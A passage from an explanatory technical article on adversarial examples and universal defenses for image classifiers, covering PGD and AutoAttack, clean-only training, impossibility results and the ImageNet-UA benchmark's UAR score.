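# Universal adversarial defense: image classifiers trained only on clean images and tested on attacks they never saw

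## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier picks the wrong class. Researchers have known about this weakness in neural networks since 2013 and have not eliminated it. The usual defense, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images and protects mainly against the kind of attack that produced them. A universal defense is trained only on clean images, which no attacker has altered, and must withstand many attacks that were not used to build it.

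### Distances, budgets and accuracies

To a classifier, a color image is a list of numbers. A picture of 32×32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, 3,072 numbers in all, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An attack adds a perturbation δ to the image x, and δ is simply another list of 3,072 numbers. The literature measures its size in three ways:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number.
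- The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, i.e. ordinary straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions.
- The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

The budget ε is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the attacked one. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

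Most experiments use one of three collections of labelled photographs:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. The customary budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in its standard version, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Models usually take them in at 224×224 pixels, and the customary ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

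Perturbation budgets measured in different distances are hard to compare. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget.

A threat model states which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute how changes to the input affect the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs, or build adversarial examples on another network and hope they also fool the target.

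Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack has to be stated because a better one may fool the classifier on more images. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real figure, and much of the trouble in this field comes from measurements that turned out to be far too high.

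### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show the effect. Suppose it tells cats from dogs by multiplying each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight and adding the products, where a positive total means "cat". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a cat scores 0.5.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount (leaving aside inputs already at 0 or 1). Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. The score ends near −0.46, so the classifier labels the image "dog".

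If a coin flip decides the sign of each change instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017 (one standard deviation). The altered image is exactly as far from the original as before in all three distances, but the effect is about 55 times smaller. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with resolution, reaching about 388 at 224×224 pixels. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail against a much fainter pattern designed to fool it.

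### Finding the worst change: FGSM and PGD

To attack a deep network, an attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find which way to push each input value, because no fixed list of weights gives that direction. The loss L, which is used to train the classifier, is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right class y. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for every input value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply.

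The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, computes this gradient once, keeps only the signs, and spends the whole ℓ∞ budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

This is the worst possible change for the cat-and-dog classifier, because the slope of a linear function is the same everywhere. The slope of a deep network varies, so the signs computed at the original image may be wrong for many inputs once the image has moved a distance of 8/255, and FGSM cannot correct them.

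Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value up or down by the step size α, following the signs.
4. Apply the projection Π: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
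5. Return to the second step, for as many rounds as the attacker can afford.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on CIFAR-10 using ten attack steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. Ten such steps could cover 20/255, so projection is needed to keep the search within the budget while letting it move along the edge of the permitted region. Tests usually use more steps than training does, with 20, 40 or 100.

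### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts an attack like this inside the learning process. With θ for the network's weights and S(xᵢ) for all images within the budget around training image xᵢ, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of L(f_θ(x′), yᵢ) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, while in the outer minimization the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. Because the weights change every round, each batch requires new adversarial examples, and a round with ten attack steps takes roughly nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Many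 recent recipes use a variant called TRADES, whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalizes any difference between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy.

Adversarial training can fail when the attack used during training is too weak. Networks trained with one-step attacks sometimes lose nearly all their robust accuracy against stronger attacks partway through training, while their clean accuracy stays high. The network has learned to make the one-step attack fail, but attacks that take more steps can still find adversarial examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) aims to prevent this failure.

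Most of adversarial training can still use one-step attacks if stronger ones follow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained an ImageNet model at length on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly at full resolution with three-step attacks. It reached 52.5% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, the same as a model trained with three-step attacks throughout. When the final stage also used one-step attacks, robust accuracy was 50.6%.

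### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracies are hard to compare unless they were measured under the same attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained ImageNet models under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks. The ResNet-101 model falls from 46.5% under PGD to 42.2% under AutoAttack, while the Swin-L model falls only from 63.9% to 62.3%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a larger gap for one fast-training method on CIFAR-10, with 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

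AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them (or can tune them badly):

- APGD-CE is PGD with a step size that adapts as the search proceeds. It raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, built from the gaps between the network's class scores. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient can round to zero and leave the search with nothing to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect the DLR loss.
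- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that help. It reads only the network's outputs.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the suite fail on it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which helps keep the suite from overrating defenses that only make gradients useless. In the tests in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), nearly all models without any defense fell below 10% accuracy under the suite.

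Some defenses add random noise or random transformations to each image, so the gradient changes between runs and the gradient from a single run can point in the wrong direction. AutoAttack's version for such models uses only the two APGD attacks and averages the gradient over 20 random runs at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

A fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack can miss a weakness peculiar to one defense. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) built an attack specifically for that defense and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 11%, compared with 62% under AutoAttack.

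RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of them for download. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, especially when AutoAttack appears to have overestimated that model's robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that the leaderboard excludes defenses that rely on randomness or an optimization loop when they classify an image, because tailored attacks often break them and testing them properly takes far more computation. The models that do well on the leaderboard all use adversarial training. Many defenses trained only on clean images are excluded, so their published figures rarely come from the same test.

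*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models in July 2026. The most robust entry on each dataset uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that smooths out small variations in the internal features of an already robust network. Two results published elsewhere should be considered alongside these entries. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) presented a large vision transformer. Wang and colleagues' biggest model has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion web images.

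| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's best (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leaderboard's best (Bunzel) | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard's best (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% |
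| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference between the two models is about 30 of the 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, the 71.0% appears to be the highest published figure, though both it and the newest model on the leaderboard date from 2024.

A perfect score on this test is probably out of reach. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model, which scored 74%. People in this small study scored around 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looked like its original class. It therefore makes more sense to compare a score of 75% with about 90% than with 100%.

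High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. On pictures made with a given model, that model agreed with an individual participant about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority of the other participants agreed with that person about 86% of the time. Robust accuracy measures stability in a small region around ordinary photographs, and these pictures lay outside that region.

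### Diffusion models

Much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 came from training on additional images made by diffusion models, the technique behind many current image generators. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a standard network trained adversarially on the original images alone reached 55.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network of similar size reached 63.4% with a million synthetic images, and 67.3% with 20 million and longer training. Diffusion models are also used more directly in defenses that never train on an attack.

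A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise, the kind in which every value gets an independent random error drawn from a bell curve. Training takes a clean image x, picks a noise level t at random, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · noise

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32, so the picture is grainy but easy to recognize. At ᾱ_t = 0.01, the weights are 0.1 and 0.995, and hardly anything is visible. The network receives x_t and t and is trained to predict the noise with the smallest squared error. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image. When the noise is heavy, many clean images could have produced the same x_t, and the prediction with the smallest expected error corresponds to their average, weighted by how probable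 each one is. To predict well, the network therefore has to learn which images are likely. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Some versions also receive a class label, so they can generate an image of a chosen class. Training uses no adversarial examples, only random noise, like the coin flips that barely changed the cat's score.

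## What a universal defense is and what counts as clean-only training

### The formal setting

A defender builds a classifier and stops changing it before any attack begins. The defender starts from clean labelled images, and a learning procedure turns them into a classifier f:

f = Learn((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ))

The test uses a list of attacks A₁, …, A_k. Each attack A_j takes a test image x, its correct label y and the finished classifier f. It returns an image from the set S_j(x), which contains every altered version of x that the threat model allows. The robust accuracy under A_j is the share of test images for which

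f(A_j(x, y, f)) = y

The attack takes the classifier as an input, but Learn takes neither the attacks nor the sets S_j. So an attack is "unseen" if the defender did not use it, even if the attacker is white-box and has every weight.

"Learn" covers the whole process of building the defense, including any network pretrained by someone else and any setting the developers picked by hand. One way to check a defense is to imagine deleting all the attack code and everything computed with it, then rebuilding the defense. If the result would be the same apart from random variation, every attack was unseen. The check doesn't cover what the developers know. Everyone who works on defenses has heard of PGD, and that knowledge probably influences their designs, but nobody can test a defense built by people who have never heard of attacks.

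Training is clean-only if no adversarial example influenced the weights, directly or through another model. An attack is unseen if the developers did not use it at any stage of building the defense. If they train only on clean images and then use PGD to choose a setting, the training is still clean-only, but PGD is no longer unseen.

### New algorithms, larger budgets and new threat models

An attack can be new to a defense because it uses a new search algorithm, has a larger budget, or makes a different kind of change to the image. Papers use "unseen" for all of these, though they are not equally hard to withstand.

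A new algorithm that searches the same set S(x) can sometimes lower accuracy a lot, even though adversarial training already aims at the worst image in that set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, against gradient-based ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together. Gradient-free attacks with the same budgets cut accuracy to about 52%. The networks had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. Most pixels in a digit picture are exactly 0, and raising one of them changes nothing until it passes the threshold, so the gradient there is zero. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels far past 0.3, but the gradient doesn't show which ones to push. An attack that tries changes and keeps the useful ones can find them. This is gradient masking,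 in which a model's gradients mislead attacks and the model looks more robust than it is.

A larger budget enlarges the set. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each version against 20-step PGD at every budget. The last row of the table shows a single network that receives the budget as an extra input.

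| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Budget as an input | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

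Robustness fades gradually beyond the training budget. At 8/255, the network trained at 4/255 scores 6.5 points lower than the one trained at 8/255, and the network trained at 1/255 scores more than 22 points lower. Training at the largest budget, however, lowers clean accuracy by 11 points.

A new threat model permits changes that were not in the old set at any budget the defender considered, and accuracy can fall much further as a result. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. When the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%. With a choice between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts (up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels), it fell to 8.7%. A network trained on rotations and shifts scored 0% under ℓ∞ attacks. Robustness sometimes transfers better than this, and the transfer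 need not be symmetric. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

A universal defense has to handle changes in attack algorithm, budget and threat model. If it was built without any attack, every algorithm, budget and threat model is new to it, except any that influenced one of the defense's settings. Its results are comparable with those of an adversarially trained model only if the comparison states which algorithms, budgets and threat models were new to that model.

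### Other meanings of "universal"

In much of the literature, "universal" describes the attack. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern δ that fools a classifier on most images, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to any image. An ordinary attack computes a new δ for each image. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, fine-tuned seven networks to resist universal perturbations. On average, the share of images that the pattern pushed into the attacker's chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on the perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. These results are weak evidence about resistance to ordinary attacks, which can fit δ to each image. A network that resists every per-image δ within a budget also resists every shared δ within it, but the reverse doesn't hold.

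Elsewhere it describes the result of adversarial training on several distances. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, define "universal robustness" as the ability to handle a range of unseen attacks as well as common corruptions, i.e. damage to images that no attacker designed. The goal is close to that of a universal defense, but the method trains on attacks throughout:

1. It makes an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 adversarial example from each training image.
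2. It trains on whichever of the two has the higher loss.
3. For images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, it also pulls the predictions under the ℓ1 attack toward those under the ℓ∞ attack. Without such a step, a network that learns to resist ℓ1 attacks quickly loses its ℓ∞ robustness.

A small CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly classified 81.2% of clean images and 44.6% of images under all of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in AutoAttack. Jiang and Singh also report 75.5% accuracy on common corruptions and 26.1% on a set of unseen attacks, counting an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack in the set.

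The last row of the table above comes from Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network, which they describe as "one-for-all". A small added module, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, turns the budget ε into a scaling and a shift for the network's internal features, so that one set of weights can behave like several specialized models. Training draws budgets at random and runs attacks at each of them, so this is adversarial training within one threat model. The network also needs an estimate of the budget at test time, which an attacker is unlikely to provide.

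Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, instead update the defense after each new attack appears. They train a first defense model on one attack, such as PGD. For each new attack, the defender receives a few labelled examples per class and adds one output per class, so a ten-class model has 40 outputs after three new attacks. An attacked cat image may be assigned to any of the four "cat" outputs, and all four count as "cat". They assume that attackers know the classifier's architecture and training data but not the defense. The defender trains on examples of every attack before the test, so none of the attacks is unseen in the sense used here.

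*Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, 2024) describes a purifier for aerial and satellite images, a system that tries to remove a perturbation before the classifier receives the image. The purifier adds Gaussian noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model trained on clean images to remove the noise. It is "universal" in the sense that one diffusion model per dataset protects several classifiers against seven attacks. On a set of overhead photographs in 21 land-use classes, the attacks reduced a standard network's accuracy from 96.38% to between 0% and 36%. With purification, accuracy under attack was between 49% and 80%.

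This is close to the definition above, with two reservations. The first is that the white-box attacks targeted only the classifier and ignored the purifier, which makes the test much easier than the formal setting allows. The second is how Yu and colleagues chose the amount of noise.

### Which training counts as clean-only

Many defenses fall between adversarial training and training only on clean images. For each, it helps to ask whether any weights were trained on adversarial examples and whether any settings were chosen based on results under an attack.

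**Training with Gaussian noise.** Some developers add random noise to the training images so that the classifier learns to tolerate it. This counts as clean-only because the noise doesn't depend on any network and isn't chosen to cause errors. If random noise counted as an adversarial example, no diffusion model would count as clean-only either. Noise does favor some threat models over others, since it makes small changes across all the pixels but doesn't rotate the image. Randomized smoothing, which derives proofs of robustness from noisy copies of an image, usually trains on such noise and also qualifies.

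A defense that uses a denoiser pretrained on web images can reasonably be called clean-only. The hundreds of millions of images may include a few adversarial examples that somebody uploaded, but nobody computed them against this defense or gave them corrected labels for it to learn from. The bigger problem is that comparing it with other defenses may be unfair, because its accuracy may come from the extra data, or even from copies of the test images, rather than from its method. Its results should be compared with those of defenses that use similar data. If the pretrained network went through adversarial training, the defense isn't clean-only, so a developer who downloads a model has to find out how its makers trained it.

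**A noise level tuned against an attack.** A purifier that adds too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and one that adds too much destroys the picture. Yu and colleagues purified 100 adversarial examples at each of 12 noise levels and passed the results through the classifier's feature layers. They ranked the levels by how far these features lay from those of clean training images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance, and used the selected level for all the images. The diffusion model's weights don't depend on the attacks but the noise level does, so their discussion is only partly right to describe the method as working "without any information from the attacks".

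If developers choose a defense's noise level from 12 options by testing each one against attacks, the training is still clean-only, but those attacks no longer count as unseen. The choice carries at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information, whereas adversarial training adjusts millions of weights. But the noise level is also the setting most closely tied to the size of the perturbation, so those few bits can effectively reveal the perturbation budget. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the level from clean accuracy alone, for example by taking the strongest noise that lowers it by no more than five points, or by publishing the results at every level. The same concern applies to a team that tests twenty designs under AutoAttack and publishes only the best, even if no design was trained on an attack.

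**A defense with a purifier fine-tuned on adversarial examples** is not clean-only, even if its classifier was never trained on an attacked image, because the purifier is part of the defense. An example is the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), which learns to map attacked images back to clean ones.

**Clean tuning of an adversarially pretrained model.** This also doesn't count as clean-only training. The last stage uses only clean images, but it starts from adversarially trained weights, and any robustness left at the end most likely comes from that earlier training. Clean training followed by adversarial training doesn't qualify either, because attacks still shape the final weights. Jiang and Singh used this order, giving a network 50 rounds of ordinary training before adversarial training, which improved both its clean and its robust accuracy.

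Sun and colleagues' method is probably the hardest case to classify, because it trains on perturbed images but doesn't perturb them to cause a wrong answer. They noticed that universal perturbations make a few internal features dominate, which lowers the entropy (a measure of how evenly activity is spread) in the network's deeper layers. So they changed clean images step by step to lower this entropy, keeping every change within a set limit, and trained the network to classify the results correctly. This isn't clean-only training, because it follows the network's own gradients to imitate what an attack does to the network. Sun and colleagues themselves call it "adversarial finetuning".

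### Ordinary training on images rewritten by a robust model

The hardest case is a network that becomes somewhat robust after ordinary training on pictures that look like normal photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues produced such networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) to test an explanation of adversarial examples.

In their account, a feature is any number f(x) computed from an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

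useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature. Some of these features are faint patterns that people don't notice but that really do help predict the class, and a small perturbation can reverse them. If that explains adversarial examples, a dataset without the fragile patterns should produce a more robust network even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues built one from CIFAR-10:

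1. They trained a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they took another image at random from the training set as a starting point. Its own features therefore had no connection with the label of x.
3. They changed this starting image in 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's last layer of features responded to it almost as it did to x.
4. They gave the result the label of x and put it in the new training set.
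5. They trained a fresh network on the new set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network instead of the robust one. They also tried starting from random noise instead of another image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
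| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rewritten with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| The same, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, images rewritten with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on rewritten images classifies about half the images correctly at a perturbation budget where an ordinarily trained network classifies fewer than one in twenty correctly. But this is not clean-only training, because an adversarially trained network determined what the rewritten images contain, and so attacks indirectly shaped the training data. The control shows this: rewriting the images in the same way with an ordinary network gives almost no robustness.

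Later tests found less robustness than the table suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the robust dataset and tested networks trained on it against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. In one comparison, accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. They also trained networks on the rewritten images without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden parts of a picture, and found hardly any robustness. They caution that random cropping and similar changes to the training images can affect such results considerably. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) suggests that robustness falls short because features that count as robust can contain useful fragile ones, so ordinary training on a robust dataset often cannot force a network to rely on the robust part.

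The experiment shows that ordinary training on suitable images can produce some robustness, but it does not show how to make such images without first training a network on attacks.

### Why no defense can resist every change

Wang, Ling and colleagues call a defense against all types of attack unrealistic because they expect new attacks to keep appearing. That prediction is based on experience, and a good defense could in principle prove it wrong. There is also a logical obstacle that no training method can remove.

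A universal defense can only be asked to resist changes that leave the true class intact, because some changes alter it. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a digit classifier that ignored all rotations would have to get one of them wrong. A classifier also can't resist every change when some image z lies within the attack budget of both a cat picture and a dog picture. If it labels z "cat", an attacker can succeed by turning the dog picture into z, and if it labels z "dog", by turning the cat picture into z. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, such a z exists for any two differently labelled pictures that differ by no more than 16/255 at every value. No formula describes exactly which changes preserve the true class, so researchers use fixed budgets as a stand-in. Bartoldson and colleagues' test with people showed that this stand-in isn't always accurate.

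Could one classifier at least resist all small changes? Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple model the answer is no. An "image" in this model is a list of d + 1 numbers. A coin flip sets the label y to +1 or −1, and then

- x₀ equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise;
- each of x₁, …, x_d is drawn from a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

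If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. Each of the 10,000 weak numbers is almost pure noise, but their sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore use the one strong number, the sum of the weak ones, or both.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can move every weak number by 0.04 toward the other label, so that the weak numbers look exactly as if they came from the other class, while x₀ keeps its value. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 or back, but this uses the whole budget, so the weak numbers don't change. Relying on x₀ gives 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, and relying on the sum gives almost 97.7% under the ℓ1 attack, but no classifier can resist both attacks.

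To see why, start with an example whose label is +1 and apply the ℓ∞ attack. Its x₀ is still usually 1, but its weak numbers now follow the pattern for −1. Then take an example whose label is −1 and apply the ℓ1 attack. Its x₀ has usually become 1, and its weak numbers follow the pattern for −1. The two kinds of attacked example have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such examples, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the mirror image, where x₀ is usually −1 and the weak numbers follow the pattern for +1. Then

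accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½ (1 + p − q)

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½ (1 + q − p)

A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks always add up to 1, so no classifier averages better than 50% across them. Stronger attacks within the same budgets could only lower that average.

The proof does not depend on how the classifier is trained, so it covers both clean-only and adversarial training. The most accurate classifier on clean data weighs x₀ and the weak numbers by how much evidence each provides. With the values above, it gets about 99% of clean examples right, 90% under the ℓ1 attack and 10% under the ℓ∞ attack, so learning the clean data perfectly does not make a classifier robust to both attacks.

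The conflict also exists between ℓ∞ changes and spatial ones. In a slightly different version of the model, Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker move x₀ to any of 49 positions, the number reachable by shifting an image up to 3 pixels in each direction. A separate classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

This result may not carry over to photographs. Tramèr and Boneh note that their model is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The result uses attack budgets exactly large enough to reverse each source of evidence completely. In other settings of the same model, a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks. Photographs probably contain evidence that survives all these changes, since people still recognize a cat after faint noise,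 a few altered pixels or a small rotation.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a milder conflict. A network trained on whichever of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was worse for each image scored 61.1% when the attacker could choose between them. Without any conflict, it could have matched the weaker of the two specialized networks, which scored 66.2%. Requiring robustness to both attacks therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, far less than in the simple model. But this network was trained on both attacks, so the result doesn't show whether a defense trained on neither could do as well.

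Attackers can also combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the budget for a rotation and shift and the rest for ℓ∞ changes. Accuracy fell from 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one type to 56.0% when it could mix them, even though the network had trained on both. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A defense can therefore resist each attack on a list and still fail on some images when two of them are combined.

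## Scoring a defense on attacks it never saw

Researchers measure accuracy on new images by keeping some images out of training. They can measure robustness to new attacks similarly, by keeping some attacks from the people who build the defense. This is harder to do well because there is no natural collection of attacks to sample from. Somebody has to invent the attacks, choose their budgets and combine the results into a score, and each of these choices can change which defense scores highest.

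### How ImageNet-UA builds its attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark. Developers may train on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but must keep six others for testing. One of the paper's motivating examples is advertisers who alter the pixels of their online ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads.

Five of the six attacks use a program that distorts an image according to a list of numbers. The program is differentiable, so an attacker can follow gradients to find the numbers that best fool the classifier. The sixth, ℓ1, changes pixel values directly.

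- JPEG works on the compressed form of the image. The JPEG format describes each small block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns. The attack adjusts the strength of each wave, under an ℓ∞ limit, and then converts the result back to pixels.
- Fog draws a foggy texture with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard tool in computer graphics, and optimizes that algorithm's parameters.
- Snow puts flakes at random places and optimizes their intensity and direction.
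- Gabor covers the image with Gabor noise, a texture made of small striped patches, and optimizes properties such as the orientation of the stripes.
- Elastic warps the image. It gives every pixel a small displacement, smooths the displacements so that neighboring pixels move together, and optimizes them within a limit.
- ℓ1 changes some pixel values by large amounts. At each step it takes the values with the largest gradients, pushes as many of them to 0 or 1 as the budget allows, and averages the result with those of earlier steps.

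Random fog or snow has little effect on a classifier. When Kang and colleagues optimized the snow, the flakes became fainter but caused more errors, just as a faint, well-chosen pattern was more effective than random noise in the cat-and-dog example. Each attack targets one wrong class picked at random. This is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies below are probably higher than they would be if any wrong class counted.

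### The UAR score

An accuracy of 40% may be poor under a weak attack and excellent under a strong one. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each model with networks trained against the very attack in question. For an attack A and a budget ε, the reference accuracy ATA(A, ε) is the best result that a network of a fixed design reached after adversarial training on A. The score, which they call UAR, adds up accuracies over six budgets:

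UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

The benchmark's overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six held-out attacks.

The table shows the published reference accuracies for Elastic, together with an invented model.

| Elastic budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
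| Invented model (%) | 80 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 232 |

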